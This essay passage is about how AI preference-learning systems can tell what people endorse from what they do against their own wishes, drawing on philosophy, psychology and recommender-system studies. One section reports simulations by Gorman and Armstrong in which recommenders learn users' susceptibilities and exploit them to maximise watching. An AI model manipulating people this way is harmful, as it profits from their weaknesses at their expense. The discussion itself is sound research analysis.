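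*Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* raises a different objection to the same idea. It argues that if approval at a higher level makes a desire a person's own, the same account should work for beliefs, but it doesn't. The paper proposes that accounts of autonomous action should address whether people have reason to have and act on their desires and beliefs. That would give a better verdict on Huck, but a machine using this standard would need its own criteria for what counts as a good reason.

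Whichever side is right about Huck's character, an assistant that only helped people act on the preferences they endorse would have helped him hand Jim over. Jim's preferences have to count too, as do those of the official's victims, so the fact that someone disowns a motive is not enough to justify helping them suppress it.

Stigma can lead people to disown desires in a way that harms them. One of Watson's examples is a man who sincerely rejects his sexual desires and blames the devil for them. Watson can partly deal with such cases because he doesn't count attitudes that come only from upbringing as values. He gives the example of someone who learned as a child to avoid divorce at all costs and still recoils from it, but no longer sees any justification for staying married. That aversion isn't one of the person's values, even if it comes with guilt. But this distinction doesn't help when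 the person still believes what they were taught. A man who sincerely believes that his desires are sinful has made a judgement that counts on Watson's test.

The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) collected reactions to a real case of this kind, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe had written about. Mark Pierpont belonged to the "ex-gay" movement and rejected his own attraction to men. Knobe argued that which side of this conflict people see as the real Pierpont depends on whether they think a gay life is worth living. The commentator Noah Millman replied that the desire and the repression both came from Pierpont, and that his real self was the one in conflict.

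### Observers favour the desires they approve of

Knobe had experimental support for this from three studies (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014), in which participants tended to see someone's "true self" in behaviour that the participants themselves considered morally good.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants imagined people very unlike themselves who had changed in some way. They judged whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" shaped by society, or from neither. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four changes for the better to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four changes for the worse and 1.46 of four morally neutral changes.

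The story about alcoholism is the closest to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. About 65 per cent of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about a change for the worse. The pattern reversed for the story about a boss, where 59 per cent saw the true self in the change for the worse and 44 per cent in the change for the better. There was no reliable difference for the story about a romantic partner.

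The other study compared participants with different politics. Everyone used a nine-point scale to rate how far various changes showed a person's true self emerging. Some changes were conservative, such as becoming religious or going from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and others were liberal, such as becoming less sexist or starting to support environmental protection.

| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
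|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect was much larger than in the original study. The list of liberal changes also included a greedy person becoming generous, which many conservatives would welcome too, so the study may understate how much observers' values influence their judgments.

Commentators have questioned whether people in other cultures think this way, and Strohminger noted in *'True self' Journal Club* that the issue had provoked strong reactions. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* provides some evidence that they do. It found the belief that the true self is good in three cultures that put more emphasis on interdependence, and also among people with a low opinion of humanity.

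Lee and Feldman's stories described people who had changed over time, so they don't show how observers judge someone who explicitly rejects a desire they still have. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) discusses that situation using three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra. In the classic version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed version, she has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could get over it and fit in with her friends. Knobe says that people tend to see this aversion as part of her true self, although they should say the opposite if they were relying on Sandra's own attitude.

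The last version removes the moral difference. Sandra is a student who feels drawn to one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. According to Knobe, most people see her unreflective attraction to the first subject as closer to her true self, the opposite of what Frankfurt's test would suggest. Knobe's blog post describes these reactions without giving figures, so it is weaker evidence than the replication.

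A philosopher could answer that ordinary intuitions about the true self are mistaken, and that Sandra in the reversed version does disown her aversion, whatever observers think. But that would mean ordinary observers often get the answer wrong, which makes judging from outside even harder. For example, a relative who disapproves of gambling will be inclined to think that the gambler, deep down, disapproves of it too.

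Asking observers what a person values, as Watson's test would require, does not avoid the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) notes that observers' moral views also affect their judgments of what a person values, whether the person is happy and whether the person shows weakness of will.

A machine could pick up the same bias from the people who label its training data, or from the text it learns to imitate. It might then report that users disown whatever its trainers disapproved of. Knobe's reversed case suggests that designers can check for this by giving the system pairs of cases in which the person's attitude keeps the same form but the good and bad desires are swapped. If the system accepts Sandra's rejection of the craving but not her rejection of the aversion, its answers reflect a judgment about heroin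 rather than Sandra's own attitude.

### Four cases

To compare the three tests, we need to fill in some details. Suppose the unwilling addict sees nothing good in the drug and plans his days to avoid it. Huck is on the raft and hasn't yet met the armed men. A retired teacher reads romance novels and is ashamed of it. She wishes she didn't want them, but when she thinks calmly, she considers them a perfectly good way to spend an evening, and she keeps her Sundays free for them. A manager sincerely condemns racial prejudice and has a policy of hiring on ability, but he also favours applicants who would "fit in", and his decisions consistently favour his own race.

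| Case and motive | Frankfurt: does the person want it to move them? | Watson: does the person judge it worthwhile? | Bratman: do their policies give it weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict's craving | No, disowned | No, disowned | No, disowned |
| Huck's sympathy for Jim | No, disowned | No, disowned | Unclear: he is carrying out a plan to free Jim but has no settled policy about his sympathy |
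| Teacher's desire for romance novels | No, disowned | Yes, endorsed | Yes, endorsed |
| Manager's racial prejudice | No, disowned | No, disowned | Unclear: one policy excludes it and another lets it in |

The addict is an easy case. The teacher is harder because she wants to be rid of her desire out of embarrassment, and she can't defend that wish when she thinks it over. Frankfurt's test still counts the desire as disowned. If she also came to believe that the novels were bad for her, Watson's test would count it as disowned too, and if she then stopped keeping her Sundays free, Bratman's probably would as well.

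Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter that would give Jim away, but he thinks about their friendship and tears the letter up, saying, "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, so he still disowns his sympathy on Watson's test. But he has now decided to act on that sympathy and to keep doing so, which makes it his own on Frankfurt's and Bratman's tests.

The manager can reject prejudice in general, but he can't disown a particular motive if he doesn't know that it influences him. His hiring record could show him the problem. If he then removed names from applications, his policy of hiring on ability would begin to govern his decisions. If he explained the figures away every year, we could reasonably doubt that he ever held that policy. In either case, the applicants are entitled to fair treatment even before anyone settles what he really wants.

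### A procedure for a preference-learning system

No single test is reliable enough to use alone, but together the tests indicate what evidence to look for. A system should begin by assuming that people's desires are their own. Otherwise, it could set aside any inconvenient preference by classifying it as one the user does not really hold.

To overcome the presumption, the system should ask the person more than once whether they reject the motive. Following Watson, it should ask when the person is calm, so not at the height of a craving and probably not the morning after. A rejection carries more weight if the person has acted on it, for example by paying for treatment or blocking a gambling site. A lack of such efforts is weaker evidence, because people who have failed many times often stop trying.

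The system also needs to find out exactly what the person objects to. The man who files his tax return late might hate the delay or only the fee, so the system could ask whether he would mind filing late if there were no fee. If he wouldn't, he does not disown his procrastination, and an assistant that relied only on his complaints would wrongly conclude that he does.

To check for shame, the system could similarly ask the teacher whether she would still want to give up romance novels if nobody ever knew that she read them. If she says no, the system should not treat her objection as a reason to help her suppress the desire. If she says yes, stigma may still be influencing her, because people can absorb others' contempt so thoroughly that they feel it when they are alone. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed would not be enough either, because someone would have to predict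 her answer.

Other people can supply facts about whether a person disowns a preference, but they should not decide the question. An addict's brother can report that the addict has checked into a clinic three times. His opinion that the addict "isn't really like that" adds little, because observers readily attribute their own values to others. The same rule should apply to professional raters and to the system itself.

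Overruling desires that a person seems to disown also raises a question of respect. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, contrasts ordinary relationships, in which people hold one another to account, with an "objective" attitude that sees a person as a problem to manage or treat. He thinks this attitude has its place, including in psychoanalysis, which aims to make the attitude less necessary. A system that kept overruling its user on the grounds that his desires weren't really his would be taking this attitude towards him. It should tell him what it has concluded and let him disagree.

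When the evidence conflicts, the system should leave the matter open and choose actions that would do little harm if it were wrong. Suppose that hiding the teacher's novels would make her better off by 2 if she disowns the desire, but worse off by 8 if she does not. If *p* is the probability that she disowns it, hiding them is worthwhile only if 2*p* is greater than 8(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.8. The system could instead ask her first, which would do almost no harm.

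Sometimes more questions will not help, because the person is divided. Watson accepts that people can have conflicts they cannot resolve, and Millman may have been right that Pierpont had one. An assistant to such a person should not pick the side it prefers and call it the real one. It can help with whatever both sides want, avoid steps that would be hard to undo, and leave the person free to change his mind. The tax case is much easier. The assistant can prepare the return in March, show it to the man and ask whether to send it.

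## Inferring preferences when people act against them

A woman's phone shows that she watched videos past midnight on 27 of the last 30 nights. She may enjoy them more than sleep, or she may mean to sleep and keep giving in. An assistant can ask her which is true, but it still needs to estimate her preferences from her behaviour, both before it asks and when it decides how much weight to give her answer.

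### Why noise can't explain a habit

Most preference-learning systems use Boltzmann rationality, the noisy-choice model in which a higher β means fewer random mistakes. For a choice between two options, its formula becomes

P(watch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the utility of watching minus the utility of going to bed. The woman watches on 90 per cent of nights, so β × gap is about 2.2. If β is 1, the model puts videos 2.2 points ahead of sleep.

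The model cannot represent someone who prefers sleep but usually fails to act on that preference. If she prefers sleep, the gap is negative, and the probability of watching cannot exceed one half. Her record is then most likely when β is 0, which makes each choice a coin toss, but it is still more than 60,000 times less likely than with videos 2.2 points ahead. Assuming that she makes more mistakes strengthens the wrong conclusion that she prefers videos. If a designer sets β to 0.5 because tired people choose badly, the same record implies a gap of 4.4, since a more erratic person would need a stronger preference to behave so regularly.

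*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

An obvious fix is to add a term for temptation, so that the woman's choice depends on β × (gap + pull). With β at 1, her record shows that the gap and the pull add up to 2.2. She might prefer videos by 2.2 and feel no pull, or prefer sleep by 3 and feel a pull of 5.2. Another year of similar nights would give a more precise total but would not help separate the gap from the pull.

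### Donut shops and detours

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's preferences by modelling how people go wrong. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to rewards that are close. A reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* sets how steep the discount is. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth more to them than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). A person who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on the thirtieth day and take the $100.

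People with this bias differ in whether they anticipate it. A *naive* planner assumes their future self will keep to today's ranking, while a *sophisticated* planner knows it won't and plans around the change.

The researchers illustrated the difference with people walking across a grid to find lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a donut shop. When she gets close, she goes in. Her route makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, because an identical shop was nearer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

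The program infers a preference from a route by considering many possible people. Each has a set of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate, a noise level and a type (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias). The program calculates how likely each person is to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. It infers from Alice's route that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to have resisted the donuts.

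Beth's detour has more than one possible explanation. If a noodle shop along her route was closed and she might not have known, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The program assigns a probability to each explanation.

When someone chose donuts on two trips and took the detour to the café on a third, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model the bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

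Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that a walker knew the area and had chosen the café before. They then rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. In another, participants without this background wrote their own explanations, which more often mentioned mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking the second donut shop better. The program ranked the explanations similarly.

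The third experiment gave weaker support. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café. An even split is within the paper's margin of 7 percentage points, and the usual 95 per cent margin for a sample of that size would be about 14. The choice of restaurants may also have affected the answers, because observers tend to attribute desires they approve of to a person's true self, and many people think a vegetarian lunch is better for someone than a donut. A version in which the walker gave in to salad on the way to a donut shop would have helped to rule this out.

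### What a bedtime lock reveals

Beth's detour is informative because it takes her out of her way and would be strange if she had no temptation to avoid. The woman with the videos could similarly set a lock that closes the video app at eleven.

Suppose that her assistant starts with an 80 per cent probability that she values midnight viewing and a 20 per cent probability that she values sleep and lapses. Both hypotheses predict her viewing equally well, so no number of late nights changes these figures. Suppose also that someone who values the viewing would set a lock with a probability of 0.05, and someone who lapses would set one with a probability of 0.6. After she sets a lock, Bayes' rule gives

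P(lapses) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

| What the assistant observes | Probability if she values viewing | Probability if she lapses | Updated probability that she lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another month of midnight viewing | Same | Same | 20% |
| One lock | 0.05 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Two independent locks | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 97% |
| No lock | 0.95 | 0.4 | 10% |

A system for inferring people's preferences should therefore look for their attempts to restrict their own behaviour, because a single lock they put on their own viewing can be better evidence than years of viewing records. It should also record when people remove these restrictions and whether they put them back.

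The second lock counts as full additional evidence only if she decided on it separately. A router timer bought a month later would qualify, but a lock copied automatically from her phone to her tablet would not. Prompting also weakens the evidence. If the phone suggests a lock during set-up and 30 per cent of contented viewers accept, one lock raises the probability that she lapses to only 33 per cent.

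The last row of the table needs care because a naive planner, who believes every evening that tonight will be different, has no reason to set a lock. If most people who lapse are naive, 0.6 is far too high, and the absence of a lock is very weak evidence.

The calculation also leaves out a third kind of person, who values late-night videos but sets locks when articles about sleep make her feel guilty. She would watch as often as the others and might set just as many locks. A lock shows that the woman has conflicting wishes, but the assistant has to assume that what she wanted when she set it at noon reflects her preferences better than her wish to watch at midnight.

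### One record, opposite preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The paper describes a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. Together these produce the person's policy, *p*(*R*) = π. A machine that observes the policy has to infer both *R* and *p*.

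Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that a machine is given a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The machine can then predict the person perfectly, and more observation would add nothing, but it still can't identify the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

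Several explanations therefore fit everything the woman does:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it | What a machine serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Rest more than videos | Well by day, badly at midnight | Help her get to bed |
| Sensible, reversed | To avoid rest | Against her own wants by day, in line with them at midnight by accident | Keep her awake |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does | Always picks the best option | Change nothing |
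| Anti-rational | To avoid doing exactly what she does | Always picks the worst option | Stop her doing any of it |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed script | Anything, since no outcome matters to her |

Russell's broad definition of behaviour doesn't remove the problem. He counts hypothetical choices and speech as evidence, but a complete policy already includes both. If the woman says, "I wish I'd gone to bed", then under the reversed explanation this is another case of her acting against what she wants.

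Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of a person's utilities, but this is harmless because doubling every utility leaves their preferences the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the machine can observe a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But when the person may be irrational in unknown ways, more environments don't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, the difference between the best a machine could have achieved and what it does achieve. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible.

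### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could do the same. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

A full explanation of the woman's behaviour must generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The last three explanations in the table consist of that program and little else. The perfectly rational one, for example, adds an instruction to score 1 for whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else, and another to choose the action with the highest score. These explanations are therefore among the shortest available. The reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and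 another to the planner.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann could only conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the shortest ones. They argue that it must contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how large the effect is, and for whom. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and individuals change their minds about it, so any account includes judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. They add that thinkers have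 looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

These arguments are less convincing than the proof. A long, detailed explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as a complicated theory may be the simplest account of some physical data. The long search may have failed because nobody knew enough about the brain. But the problem of the reversed explanation remains even if the conjecture is false. A strict preference for brevity might favour one version by a few characters, but which one would depend on the programming language, and no observation could change the result.

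*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that a tie like this is harmless in physics, because when two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But we can also attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is the purpose in *preferences as an instinctive stance*. The woman's assistant could predict her equally well with either version, but it would dim the lights under one and play another video under the other.

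Examining a person's brain would only partly help us infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house who matches her opponent's bet instead of folding. Only four tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could see that her decision procedure used the cards, we could conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards. In practice, we would watch how she plays when she knows his hand, and interpret her behaviour using our existing assumptions about people.

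### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are more likely. Evans and colleagues relied on one when they treated steep discounting as a bias and a person's undiscounted utilities as their real preferences. This assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to eat less sugar, but less so for a dying man who wants to enjoy himself now.

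Evans and colleagues also had to decide in advance which errors to include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a list of known biases may omit important ones. An algorithm could instead learn people's biases and preferences together, but if nothing limited what counts as a bias, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would apply.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes several kinds of normative assumption. Some are so obvious that few people would think to state them, for example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern how to resolve a person's internal conflicts, for example by ranking moral values above tastes or by discounting prejudices the person is unaware of. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write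 by hand. They expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the machine learns and then revise the assumptions. They also note that programmers may add assumptions without realising it when they correct "obvious" errors or label data.

One reply is that shared human psychology rules out most of the strange explanations. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, which they think may avoid the problem.

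This reply works well against the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, because nobody would believe either of a neighbour. It is less useful for the woman's videos, because people with the same psychology can still disagree about whether late-night viewing is a lapse or a pleasure. People can also all agree and be wrong, as Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would have been in saying that his sympathy for Jim was the mistake.

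The people who build a system should supply its most general assumptions. They can rule out anti-rational explanations and treat what people say they want as evidence of what they want. They should publish these assumptions so that others can object to them. But the person who has a particular habit should decide whether it is a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of themselves change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. These are good reasons to ask more than once and to compare the answers with evidence such as locks, but they don't give programmers or paid raters a better claim to decide.

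### The danger of knowing someone's weaknesses

A machine that learns when people act against their preferences can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated recommender systems that choose one of 1,000 videos each day and earn a point if the user watches it to the end. Each simulated user has five numbers for their tastes and five for their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. The more closely a video matches all ten, the more likely the user is to finish it.

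Users finished about 77 per cent of the videos chosen by a system that had all ten numbers, and about 46 per cent of those chosen by a system that always picked the video they would like best. The researchers also scored how much users gained compared with doing something else, and the average was about −2.4 for the first system and about +3 for the second. A system that started with information only about users' tastes served them less well over time, because it learned which tricks worked on them.

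The simulation assumes that tricks add nothing to a user's enjoyment, so its numbers illustrate the risk rather than measure it. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn people's preferences directly rather than deduce them from a model of people's biases. That would be safer, but it is hard for the woman with the videos. An assistant that learns that she wants to sleep and watches anyway also learns when she is easiest to tempt. Her protection has to come from what the system is rewarded for, and a system rewarded for minutes watched should not have this information.

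### Inferring motives from screen records

Newer methods use richer records than a list of choices. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) studies recommender systems. It models what people watch as a mixture of enrichment and temptation, and allows for the other things they could be doing. Viewing history isn't enough for this, so the paper identifies what a system would also need to know about users' experience away from the platform. In simulations, some of them based on the MovieLens film data, its algorithm gave users more enrichment than conventional recommenders. The results show only that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes.

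*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to infer people's motives from several days of computer use. The software takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and a model describes what the person is doing. Another model then looks for observations that conflict or form a pattern, and suggests a motive that would explain them. It does this for each day and then across days.

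The same behaviour can be explained by different motives. Someone who handles a lot of small administrative tasks might be taking on too much, if they also volunteer for extra work, or putting off urgent work, if they have a lot of it unfinished. Language models are trained on many human explanations of behaviour, so they will probably suggest motives that people find believable and leave out anti-rational ones. Their suggestions therefore rely on normative assumptions that nobody has written down.

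In the first test, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. The inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier system. The earlier system was likely to score lower on this question because it mostly reported facts, such as that someone was applying for a PhD. The inferred motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the earlier system's statements averaged 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

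In the second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed for their own tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For a report on AI and social media, the assistant that used only the task offered to write an outline. The assistant that used inferred motives offered to break the report into small steps with scheduled breaks, because it had inferred that the user switched between websites when work felt difficult.

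These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group and rest on whether people recognised themselves in the descriptions. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. People can find a description of themselves striking even when it is not true, and the tests did not measure whether the inferred motives predicted participants' later behaviour or whether participants endorsed those motives.

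Zhao and colleagues also report some mistakes. The system observed one woman only during her spring break, and she said that its statements described who she was that week. Another participant found some of the statements overdramatic. The system noted that one man's frequent cooking with friends conflicted with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, although the statement made him wonder whether his life was in disarray. The system could have pointed out the conflict and asked whether he wanted to cook less.

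## Checking inferred preferences against what people endorse

When Zhao and colleagues showed a man their software's inference that his cooking was a problem, he could tell them that it wasn't. Most recommender systems get much less correction. Their makers infer what people want from clicks and viewing time, then check the inference against more of the same data, so a mistake can easily go unnoticed. A proper audit compares the inference with evidence that wasn't used to make it, such as what people say about an hour they have just spent or what they would pay to cut it short.

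### When longer sessions mean less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose owners want to make users happy but can see only how long users stay. They compare the owners to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

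Each user in the model has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". If an item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking system 1's impulsiveness into account.

The outcome depends on four numbers. While system 2 is still interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and *q* is the probability after each item that it wants more. The probability that an item hooks system 1 is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The time an item takes would be worth *W* if the user spent it elsewhere. On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. This gives

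average items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user stays away if the value would be negative. If *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, system 2 wants five items and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items per visit | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

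The owners would see engagement rise steadily and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gains nothing from them.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If better content raised *q* to 0.9 with no moreishness, the average visit would last 10 items and be worth 20. Raising *p* to five-sixths instead would also produce an average visit of 10 items, but it would be worth only 5. The owners can't distinguish these cases by session length. They also can't assume that all moreishness is bad, because tempting items may be more enjoyable too. If *v* rose from 3 towards 4 as *p* rose towards 1, the user would do best with *p* at about 0.55. Engagement can be misleading even when nobody is tempted, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have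 been enough.

Surveys can help separate these cases. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The owners can also ask how long people meant to stay. In the row where *p* is 0.8, people want five items and watch nine. Aiming only to close that gap would be a mistake, because someone who never visits has no regretted use.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is a normative assumption, and it fits some people badly. The retired teacher, for example, might say in a survey, out of shame, that she reads too many romance novels.

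### What it costs to steer a feed

A user who dislikes what a feed offers could try to retrain it by refusing the tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead the user would have to plan to make this worthwhile. In the paper's model, the user's system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 decides how long to spend on it. The algorithm recommends whatever it expects to hold people longest, and it revises its estimate of each user as they accept or refuse.

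One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. If enough other users are happy with the tempting choice, the algorithm will start by offering her the singer. If she refuses, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later recommendation. By Shirali's formula, she should refuse only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, she would have to look more than 20 ahead. People who don't look that far ahead accept what they are offered, so the algorithm keeps offering it.

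A button for signalling disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If each press reduces her payoff by 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25, because the algorithm can infer what she wants from the press and she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves. Real users are less well informed, which probably makes steering harder. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that people who haven't tried to change their feed are content with it.

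### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

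Milli and colleagues report the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
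| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility in political tweets towards the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Warmth towards the reader's own political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed. When asked, people favoured that feed only very slightly overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. The failure was limited, because the algorithm mostly chose tweets that people were about as happy to see as the chronological ones, but it chose badly on politics, where it also amplified anger the most.

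Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. When the researchers broke ties in the ratings in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. That improvement came from the researchers' view of what a good feed contains, since the readers had rated the tied tweets equally.

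The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer experiment that compared engagement-based and chronological feeds with one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and likely toxic posts. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The altered feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

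Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for a bias that people might reject more firmly. People tend to show more prejudice in snap decisions than in considered ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions may overestimate how prejudiced they want to be. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased. The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. The News Feed, which learns from quick reactions to friends' posts, favoured posts by friends of the user's own race or religion. They detected no such bias in "People You May Know", which learns from users' more deliberate choices of friends.

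The two Facebook algorithms differ in more than how quickly people make the choices they learn from, so the laboratory result is the better evidence about cause. But ranking posts by what people said they wanted also reduced the bias towards their own group, which Milli and colleagues contrast with their own finding about politics. They suggest that people may favour their political side more deliberately than their race or religion. A manager who sincerely condemns racial prejudice should therefore worry about hiring software that learns from how he skims applications, but he would find it harder to disown software that learned his political loyalties.

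### Paying to use a phone less

People can tell a survey that they would like to spend less time online without doing anything about it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave people a way to act on that preference. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so in most cases people couldn't lift a limit when they hit it.

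People with access to the limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others over 12 weeks, a reduction of 16 per cent. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones tight enough to constrain their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature. The surveys had encouraged people in this group to choose limits that matched their ideal use. This makes each limit weaker evidence of a lapse, as with a bedtime lock that a phone suggests during set-up, but the evidence is stronger when someone keeps the limit for weeks.

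In a second random assignment, Allcott and colleagues offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three after that. The researchers take this as evidence that using the apps is partly a habit.

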